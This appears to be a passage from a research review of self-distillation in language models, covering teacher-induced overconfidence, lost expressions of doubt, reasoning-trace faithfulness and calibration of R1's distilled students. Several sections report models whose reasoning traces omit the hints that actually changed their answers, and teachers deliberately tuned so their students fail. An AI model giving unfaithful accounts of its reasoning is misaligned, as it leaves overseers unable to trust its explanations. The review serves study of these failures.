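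Proposition 3 is that helpful context biases the target upwards. If the teacher's average chance of success is at least μ(X) for every question and higher for some, then E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0. This result is little more than the assumption averaged over all questions, but the assumption is realistic because developers choose contexts that help.

The first and third propositions can't both hold for the same contexts, because the first requires the teacher's chance of success, averaged over contexts, to equal the student's, and the third requires it to be higher. Suppose again that the student is right 60% of the time. If the privileged context is a marker's verdict on the student's answer, μ_T is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. The average is 0.6, and a student that learned this average would be calibrated. If the context is a worked solution that lets the teacher answer correctly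 95% of the time, μ_T is 0.95 in every case, and a student that learns it is overconfident by 35 points. The overconfidence therefore comes from the third proposition's condition, in which the teacher's confidence reflects how well it can answer with help.

A teacher with a worked solution could in principle mark the student's answer against it and give low confidence to wrong answers. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the solution ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher can copy. Models are also poor at marking. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, showed Qwen3 models partly finished answers to maths problems and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even with the worked solution in the prompt, the models flagged only 13% to 26% of the answers that contained an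 error. The largest model was much better at using a solution to answer problems itself. On a separate set of hard problems, having the solution raised its success rate from 0% to 59%.

### Does a surer teacher make a surer student?

Proposition 2 is about the teacher, and it is less certain that the result extends to the student. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves nearly the opposite for the forward divergence. The student again does best by averaging the teacher's distributions, here over all the contexts that fit the question, and the entropy of this average is at least as high as the average entropy of the teacher's distributions. An extreme case is the earlier student that learned 50% from a teacher that was always 99% sure.

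If a question always comes with the same solution, the question determines the solution, so strictly speaking nothing is hidden from the student. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their result to solutions the student can't derive.

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) notes that the averaging result doesn't fully carry over to the reverse divergence, which Zhang and colleagues use. If the teacher is 99% sure of one answer half the time and 99% sure of the other answer the rest of the time, the reverse divergence also leads the student to 50%, because the log-odds for 99% and 1% cancel out. But it makes the student surer than averaging would when some contexts leave the teacher almost certain and others leave it mildly inclined the same way, as with the 0.999 and 0.6 of the earlier example. So whether a student becomes surer has to be measured. In one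 of Hossain and colleagues' runs with a forward divergence, the student's entropy climbed to 0.70. It reached only 0.49 when they trained mostly on attempts that had ended in a right answer, where the teacher's extra information matters less.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose faster

Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing and calling a software tool. The discrimination figures use their stricter measure, which gives no credit for ties.

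| Model and task | Method | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, science | SDFT | 89.7% → 97.2% | 31.0% → 49.1% | 58.7 → 48.1 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen3, science | SDPO | 89.7% → 93.5% | 31.0% → 80.6% | 58.7 → 12.9 | 0.307 → 0.571 |
| Qwen3, tools | SDFT | 97.1% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 67.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Qwen3, tools | SDPO | 97.1% → 97.3% | 64.7% → 66.2% | 32.4 → 31.1 | 0.396 → 0.504 |
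| Olmo 3, science | SDFT | 83.1% → 88.2% | 33.8% → 45.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo 3, science | SDPO | 83.1% → 94.9% | 33.8% → 63.0% | 49.3 → 31.9 | 0.488 → 0.505 |
| Olmo 3, tools | SDFT | 91.1% → 98.1% | 54.4% → 67.6% | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.351 → 0.503 |
| Olmo 3, tools | SDPO | 91.1% → 98.5% | 54.4% → 68.0% | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.351 → 0.494 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, distillation narrows the overconfidence gap in all eight comparisons, because accuracy rises by more than confidence, although they write that distillation widens it. The expected calibration error and the Brier score also improve in all eight, but the students are still badly overconfident.

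Discrimination improves in six comparisons and falls in two. The collapse to 0.085 comes from a student that gives nearly every answer almost 100%, so most pairs are ties. When a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, for example, an SDFT student called the right tool but added a Bible version and a language that nobody had asked for. The call counted as wrong, and the student's confidence was 1.00. (The SDFT accuracies on tools are all multiples of 1/68, so the test probably had only 68 tasks, and Qwen3's improvement there was two more right answers.)

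Models can be this overconfident without learning from a privileged teacher. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and has no teacher. GRPO produced higher calibration error than SDPO in three of the four settings.

The evidence for harm is stronger when students are tested on a subject they didn't train on. Zhang and colleagues trained SDFT students on one of the two tasks and tested them on the other. The overconfidence gap was wider than the original model's in all four cases, though by less than a point in three. In the fourth, Olmo 3 trained on tools and tested on chemistry, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9% while mean confidence rose from 83% to 90%. This is what we would expect if the student learned to sound certain in general but to be right only about the subject it trained on. Training on a second task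 can also undo discrimination. Qwen3's discrimination on tools was 0.000 after it trained on chemistry and then on tools.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy trains the student to state its measured success rate in place of the teacher's confidence.

### The loss of "wait" and "hmm"

A model can also express doubt while still working on a problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the student that weighed Cleisthenes against Pericles. They chose 100 maths problems that it solved between one and four times in eight attempts, gave it varying amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps".

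| Help in the prompt | Right | Length in tokens | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| The model's own rewriting of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Words of doubt fell from 182.5 to 8.8 partly because responses became seven times shorter, but the rate of doubt per token also fell by two thirds. Most of the teacher's added confidence is justified, since it is right 98% of the time when it can see the solution. The student that learns from it can't see the solution and is right 30% of the time.

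Kim, Luo and colleagues tested whether this matters by training the model on 800 of its own correct responses. The model wrote one set without help and the other with the full solution in view.

| Accuracy on | Before training | After 800 unaided responses | After 800 responses with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME25 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
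| AMC23 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. Every response in both sets was correct, so a developer who filtered only for correct answers would have accepted either one.

On-policy training with SDPO caused similar damage. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the model's accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40% of its original value, whereas GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Another language model counted 21 expressions of doubt per response in the original model and 9 after SDPO. The student's average token entropy, a measure of its internal uncertainty, also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248. In Qwen3-8B with its reasoning trace switched off, entropy started low and hardly changed.

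The training signal is especially strong at words that express doubt, where the divergence between student and teacher was 1.9 to 6.8 times its average. "Hmm" at the start of a sentence had the largest divergence. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty raised its count of such words from 8.8 to 31.4 but prevented little of the loss in accuracy. Updating the teacher slowly along with the student made the problem worse, probably because the teacher then took on the student's growing confidence.

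One AIME24 problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers formed by the rows add up to 999 and the numbers formed by the columns add up to 99. The SDPO student worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It had written down the condition on the column numbers, but its count ignored that this condition requires the digits in the top row to add up to 8. The GRPO model worked out this requirement, checked its result against several examples and gave the right answer, 45.

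### Is doubt what the student is missing?

Responses written with the solution in view express less doubt than unaided ones, but they are also much shorter and may skip steps that only the solution made obvious. To isolate the effect of doubt, Kim, Luo and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and penalised every use of the ten words of doubt, even in correct responses. The responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

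This is good evidence that suppressing these words does harm, but it is less clear that the harm comes from losing doubt. "Check" and "alternatively" were among the ten words, so the penalty probably also discouraged the model from checking its work or trying another method. Penalising ten equally common neutral words for comparison would have made the test stronger.

Their companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removed expressions of doubt without showing the model any solution. The researchers told five models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt" and trained each on 800 of its own correct responses. All five then solved fewer of the 30 problems in AIME24. The 32-billion-parameter student of R1 went from 24 right to 13, and the 7-billion one from 15 to 9. The smaller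 declines, such as from four right to two, could easily be due to chance. The damage therefore doesn't require a hidden solution, although responses written to this instruction may also have been shorter and may have come from easier problems.

The researchers also tried the reverse. They cut off failed attempts partway, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" that gave no hint of where the mistake was, and let the model continue. About 15% of these attempts then reached the right answer. Some would have done so without the sentence, since a second try sometimes succeeds, but when the cut came 90% of the way through, continuing without it hardly ever worked.

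In the four reasoning models that the companion study examined, only about 24% of the corrections that began with an unprompted doubt came when the reasoning had gone wrong. These doubts are therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, but they are useful because they make the model recheck its reasoning, and an unnecessary check uses only a few tokens. Whether the written steps are the real basis of the answer is a separate question.

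### Why surer reasoning helped in chemistry

In chemistry, SDPO made responses shorter and more confident, and it raised accuracy faster than GRPO did. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the range of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same types. The maths set has about 14,000 varied problems, and its test problems come from other sources.

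They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME24 and MATH500, neither of which was in the training data, SDPO did worst when trained on the fewest problems. A student that has practised one type of problem many times can solve it without stopping to reconsider, but it then lacks that habit when it meets another type.

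This also helps explain Zhang and colleagues' results, which use chemistry questions from the same collection. SDPO raised Qwen3's accuracy on those questions to 80.6%, so most of its new confidence was justified. Its confidence was less justified on other subjects.

### Training without the solution

Later studies suggest that showing the teacher a solution contributes less to the student's gains than the method's design implies. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained a small Qwen3 model with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt. The teacher always used a long reasoning mode that the student didn't use during training. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points without any solution, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage was not statistically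 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The same study weakens the case that students become less accurate because they express less doubt. The teacher lowered the probability of words like "wait" and "check" both in the short responses that improved students and in the long ones that made them worse. Relaxing the training loss at these words barely changed how often students used them. Pressure against doubt therefore can't fully explain why some training runs succeed and others fail, though it may do more harm to a student that relies on long reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, attributes the lost accuracy to the kind of privileged information the teacher sees, and ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

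Hossain and colleagues found that the teacher's advantage is largest on attempts where the student fails. When they cut off a small model's failed attempts and let it continue, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without it. For attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. About 70% of ordinary training falls on attempts that fail. Training an 8-billion-parameter model mostly on correct attempts, and replacing the worked solution with another of the model's own attempts, raised its average score by 3.2 points. The standard method raised it by 0.1 points.

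Qiu and Agarwal got their largest gains when the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered without a long reasoning trace. There, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored those whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 for the 8-billion one. A developer can therefore sometimes withhold the solution from the teacher without losing accuracy, which would remove one source of unearned certainty. But the student would still learn from a teacher that had reasoned at greater length, and Qiu and Agarwal measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how sure such a student would be of its answers.

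## Do the teacher's reasons become the student's reasons?

A pupil can learn that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees by taking her teacher's word for it or by going through the proof with the teacher. Her belief depends on the teacher's honesty and competence in the first case, but it needn't in the second, because she can check each step herself. Training a student model on reasoning traces looks more like the second case, since the student gets the teacher's argument along with its answer. But the student might reproduce the argument without following it, as a pupil can copy out a proof she doesn't understand.

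### Having a reason and using it

Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the "basing relation". A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. The evidence is a good reason for her belief, but her belief isn't based on it.

On the usual account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it. This suggests testing whether the belief goes away when the reason is removed. The test can mislead in both directions. Someone who has read a proof and also heard a trusted mathematician endorse the theorem will still believe it after learning that the proof is flawed, although the proof was part of her basis for believing it. Another reader might accept a theorem because the notation in the proof impressed her, without following a line of it. She would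 stop believing the theorem if the proof were taken away, but she never believed it for the reason the proof gives.

Philosophers also dispute whether a speaker can pass on understanding as well as knowledge. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so takes abilities, such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ. People don't usually gain these abilities just by accepting what somebody says. Linda Zagzebski holds that a teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which a pupil may come to understand for herself. Kenneth Boyd replies that some understanding is easy enough to get from testimony. A driver who hears that the road is closed because a tree has fallen across it presumably understands why. The two views may be closer than they look, since the driver already knows how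 a fallen tree blocks a road and has little left to work out.

### What a student might do with a trace

A student trained on reasoning traces may use the steps it writes to reach its answer. It may instead have learned only the form of the traces, so that it writes the right kinds of sentences in the right places without getting their content right. Or it may reach the answer another way, such as by recalling it, and write the steps without using them. The last two often occur together, because a student that has learned only the form must get its answers some other way.

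| Test | If the student uses the steps | If it has learned only their form | If it reaches the answer another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into a step | The answer changes to match | The answer has no regular relation to the error | The answer stays the same |
| Mark steps and answers separately | Right answers mostly follow right steps | The steps read well but are often wrong | Right answers follow wrong steps |
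| Train on wrong content in a normal structure | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy hardly changes |

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and analysis, and asked for an answer before any reasoning and again after each step. For three students of R1, the final answer differed from the first in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The students' confidence in their final answer often jumped near the last step.

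So these students' reasoning helps determine their answers, rather than only justifying answers they had already settled on. Some of this dependence may be an artefact of training, though, because the students have practised answering only after a long trace and are much less certain when they answer immediately. The instruction-tuned models were often just as accurate in the end.

An answer can depend on a reasoning trace without depending on the reasons stated in it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. In two of the R1 students, traces that never acknowledged the cue still raised the model's confidence in the cued answer step by step. The answers depended on these traces, but the traces omitted the reason for favouring the cued option.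 *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a faithful trace as one whose steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually uses, so these traces were unfaithful by that definition.

Teachers also leave out some of what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that R1 acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A developer who trains a student only on such models' final answers will therefore give it mostly explanations that omit the hint.

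Other experiments alter the steps directly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test that changed numbered steps in solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and sorted 1,603 continuations, partly by whether the model bypassed the change or carried the error forward. A probe on the model's hidden states was 89.4% accurate at identifying continuations that carried the error forward and 74.6% accurate at identifying those that bypassed it. The student apparently relies on a step in some cases and ignores it in others, and its internal state differs between them. However, the altered steps came from the solution that the model writes after its reasoning trace, so a student that bypassed an error may have been relying on the trace.

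In *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), small changes to the activations of models distilled from R1, made during the reasoning, could flip the final answer. This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't settle whether the answer depends on what the steps mean, because changing the activations may disturb a model in ways that have little to do with that meaning.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) gives more reason for doubt. It classifies the causal structure connecting the question, the steps and the answer, and finds the ideal structure only 50% of the time in three models distilled from R1. Distillation had raised their scores, but they showed the ideal structure no more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models. This is hard to reconcile with the 65% figure unless many of the changed answers came about in the wrong way, as the experiment with cues suggests.

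Students come to attend to the same parts of a trace as their teachers. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and its teacher both read 128 of the teacher's traces. Most of the agreement in their attention existed before the student learned from this teacher. After distillation, the correlation between their rankings of the most attended sentences rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on one set of problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on another.

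### Right answers after wrong steps

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built traces whose steps a program could check. One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace first classifies the relation between the jobs ("during"), then picks out the line about the museum.

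Bhambri and colleagues trained some students on correct traces and others on traces that had the wrong relation and the wrong line but were always followed by the right answer. A small Llama student trained on the incorrect traces classified the relation as "overlap", picked out a job at the Royal Air Force College in 1959, and answered "History Museum of Armenia".

| Dataset and student | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
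|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Students trained on correct traces got more answers right than those trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, and fewer in three. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, the Qwen student trained on incorrect traces got 95.2% of the answers right. It never picked out the right facts in its steps, so it must have been reaching its answers another way.

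Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that right steps and right answers are statistically independent in the students trained on incorrect traces. But their test showed only the lack of a significant link, which doesn't establish independence. For one student, the result was fairly close to significant (a statistic of 2.93, where the threshold was 3.84).

They also trained students on R1's own long traces, and most of the students reached their highest accuracy this way. But in a survey of 100 people, those who read these traces rated them 3.3 out of 5 for help in understanding the model's conclusion. The short correct traces scored 4.9.

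A student that writes no steps can answer most of these questions easily, as the column for training on answers shows, so the student hardly needed the steps. Medical questions are harder. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 traces by DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on American medical licensing questions. Another language model then checked each step separately for factual errors.

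| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, majority vote of 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error, language-model judge | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, first clinician | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Steps with a factual error, second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% |

The student's answers and calibration improved, but its stated reasons got worse. The same judge found errors in 17.3% of the teacher's steps, so the student hadn't simply copied the teacher's mistakes. Even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In one such case, the distilled student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

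After distillation, the student seems to depend more on its reasoning steps than it used to, although fewer of them are true. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the student picks its answer first and then makes up support for it, and they found the opposite. They asked for the answer at successive points in the trace. Before any reasoning, the student's average probability for its answer was lower after distillation (0.64 against 0.75), and it dropped further as the reasoning went on.

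The student can reach the right answer through false steps because it is choosing from a short list. A mistake about option C does no harm if the answer is D. In 123 of the 159 questions that distillation turned from wrong to right, the right option had already been the student's second choice, so a small change was enough to correct the answer.

Step errors rose less in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They did not rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, and they fell in Mistral-7B, which was much worse at medicine to begin with. Jiang and colleagues think the danger is greatest for a student that can imitate an expert's manner but lacks the knowledge to fill in every claim.

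### Wrong content in a normal structure

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct maths traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained a new copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

| Training traces | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
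| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that all end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All the digits replaced | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

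A student trained on traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random kept more than half of the improvement, even though the replacements produce steps like "1 + 1 = 3". Putting correct steps in the wrong order eliminated the improvement. The result with all the digits replaced shows that content matters too, contrary to Li and colleagues' conclusion that only structure does. A student that can already do arithmetic can apparently learn from traces with many nonsensical steps, as long as some sensible ones remain. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many good steps.

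The student trained on shuffled steps seems to have learned only the form of reasoning. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It wrote longer responses than the student trained on intact traces, referred to calculations it had never made, and did no better than the original model.

A trace can also have true steps, a sensible order and the right answer, and still be a bad example. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of solutions to 935 maths problems. For the first set it saw only the problem, and for the second it also saw the answer and was asked to write reasoning that led to it. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and trained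 a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without seeing the answer scored 95.1% on the MATH-500 test, about the same as the original model, and 71.7% on harder AIME problems. The copy trained on the other set scored 78.9% and 44.4%.

The harm came mostly from asking the model to argue towards a given conclusion. Seeing the answer wasn't the main problem, since students scored 93.7% and 94.3% when the answer stayed visible but the instructions were more neutral. Length doesn't explain the difference either, because solutions of the first kind did no harm when Lee and colleagues cut them to the length of the second. The student picked up the habit of arguing towards a conclusion, giving its final answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of its own solutions, against 36.5% for the other student, although nobody had shown it any answers.

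This is the basing relation on the teacher's side. Stephen Wright thought a speaker's reasons can support the hearer's belief if she makes her claim because of those reasons. The model that wrote the second set had its conclusion first and then found reasons for it. Some traces in Jiang and colleagues' medical data were also written by a teacher that had seen the right option. They made up only 4.3% of the data, but removing them cut the rise in step errors by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model only has to select an answer, so a developer who used only those tests wouldn't notice the damage to the student's mathematics.

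### Checking without knowing when to stop

Rechecking a result is useful only if the outcome depends on whether there is a mistake. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, produced students that had lost this connection, by deliberately making their teachers hard to learn from. They used reinforcement learning to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_{\text{task}}(s)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_C)$$

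where π_θ is the teacher being tuned, π_T is the original teacher and π_C is a small model that stands in for future students. The first term rewards good answers, and the second keeps the teacher close to its original self. The third depends on the sign of η. With η = −1, the teacher earns more for text that the small model would also find likely, which should make it easier to learn from. With η = +1, it earns more for text that the small model would find unlikely. (Zhan and colleagues call this "calibration", but it has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy.)

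They tuned Qwen3-8B both ways, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the stand-in, and then distilled each version into a student with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Model | Maths | Common sense | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 62.5% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Teacher tuned to be easier to distil | 66.3% | 84.1% | 69.4% |
| Teacher tuned to be harder to distil | 65.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% |
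| Student before distillation | 52.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% |
| Student of the original teacher (on-policy) | 50.2% | 74.0% | 45.7% |
| Student of the easier teacher | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.6% |
| Student of the harder teacher | 21.5% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

The harder teacher answers slightly better than the original, but its student's performance collapses. A user comparing the teachers' scores would have no reason to prefer one. Gemma models showed a similar pattern, though the easier teacher's student gained less. Companies might use the method to stop others from copying their models.

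Zhan and colleagues looked at questions that students usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterward. Some of the wrong responses were fluent but false, and some got stuck repeating a phrase. In others, the student reached the right intermediate answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and switched to a wrong one. When the researchers gave the teacher the beginning of these responses, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

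In one example problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The misled Qwen student correctly works out that she earns $18 a day, then checks the result over and over without finishing. The harder teacher also reaches $18 early in its trace, then discusses adding irrelevant numbers that would "confuse the model", but still ends with the right answer. The student has learned to keep going after it reaches the answer, but not to return to the answer and finish as its teacher does.

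In the test with the shared beginning, the student had already worked out the answer, which rules out the explanation that it couldn't. The test doesn't quite isolate the effect of distillation, because the teacher is also a larger and better model. Giving the same beginnings to the student model before distillation would have been a fairer comparison.

The reason the tuning works is also less clear than Zhan and colleagues suggest. In on-policy distillation, the loss can favour a wrong solution over a right one to the same problem. With the original teachers, this happened in 22% to 66% of cases, depending on the models and the task. For Qwen on maths, tuning lowered the figure from 36% to 32% in the easier teacher and raised it to 46% in the harder one, which fits their account. But for Gemma on maths, the easier teacher was slightly further from the student than the original teacher was,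 on the token-level measure that tuning was supposed to reduce.

These teachers were built to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary students fail this way. A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary distillation, where a student's small departures from its teacher's text build up, as described earlier. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) attributes this to differences in reasoning style between the two models. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring whether a correct solution suits a particular student by giving the student part of it and counting how often the student can finish it. A low count suggests that the solution, though correct, is too hard for that student.

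### Solving problems the teacher never showed

The best evidence that students learn more than conclusions is that they solve new problems. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. The answers to those problems weren't in the training data, so the student can't have copied them. Finished solutions alone weren't enough, since a student trained only on them did worse than the original model. On Hills's account, understanding something includes being able to handle new cases.

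*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes the stronger claim that distillation can teach a student ways of reasoning that the original model lacked. It tested whether ordinary models would reason like trained ones when their hidden states were steered towards different kinds of reasoning step. Steering closed most of the gap with models trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that those models had mainly learned when to use abilities they already had. It closed less of the gap with distilled students, especially small ones, and the paper attributes this to the new ways of reasoning they may have learned.

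Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the teacher's reasons become the student's. After distillation, their student models did about as well in one attempt as they had in the best of 2 to 16 attempts before it. Llama-3.1-8B, which had solved fewer than 10% of one set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the same traces. This looks more like the models getting better at finding answers they could already reach sometimes, as Jiang and colleagues' medical student model did.

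*ReJump* (2025) suggests how a student might do that. It maps each response as a tree of partial solutions with jumps between them, and by this measure distilled students mostly resemble their teachers more than the models they started as. The solutions the students tried were correct less often than the original models' were, but the students tried more solutions, and more varied ones, so they got more right answers.

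Such a student seems to learn from its teacher how to search for reasons. When it solves a new AIME problem, its steps can't be the teacher's reasons, because the teacher never gave it any for that problem. Zagzebski thinks a good teacher can do something close to this for a pupil. Learning how to search works well in mathematics, where a student can derive most of what it needs from the problem and test it along the way. A student model in medicine that has learned to weigh diagnoses as its teacher does still has to supply the facts about each disease, and it can't get facts it never learned by rechecking its reasoning.

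## Are distilled models as sure as their teachers, and as well calibrated?

R1's students are less well calibrated than R1, and they seem to be surer of their answers although they are right less often. It is harder to say whether distillation made their calibration better or worse than it would otherwise have been, because researchers have made different comparisons and got different answers. They have compared students with their teacher, with the same model before distillation, and with a sibling, meaning a model trained differently from the same base. Some checked confidence against accuracy, while others checked a model's wording against its internal confidence.

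### R1 and its students

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison with a teacher in *Thinking Out Loud*. They asked R1, two of its students and several ordinary models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. The students had learned from about 600,000 reasoning traces and 200,000 other examples. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for R1, the larger student and that student's instruction-tuned sibling. The first four tests mostly require reasoning, and the last two mostly require factual knowledge.

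| Test | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 68.0%, 0.136 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 9.7%, 0.752 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 68.7%, 0.082 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 39.4%, 0.411 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 60.3%, 0.160 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 31.2%, 0.446 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 89.3%, 0.081 | 73.3%, 0.152 | 42.7%, 0.472 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 29.7%, 0.324 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 5.3%, 0.623 |
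| FreshQA (facts) | 53.5%, 0.299 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 35.2%, 0.438 |

R1 had a lower calibration error than both of its students on every test. This was still true when Zeng and colleagues asked the models for a probability instead of a percentage, and when they had the models state their confidence in a second step.

The students' lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On AIME, the larger student was right almost as often as R1, but its ECE was nearly twice as high and it was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.94). AIME is a small test, though, with 60 problems and five attempts at each. On GPQA-Diamond, SuperGPQA and FreshQA, the two models had practically the same AUROC, but the student was too sure of its answers overall.

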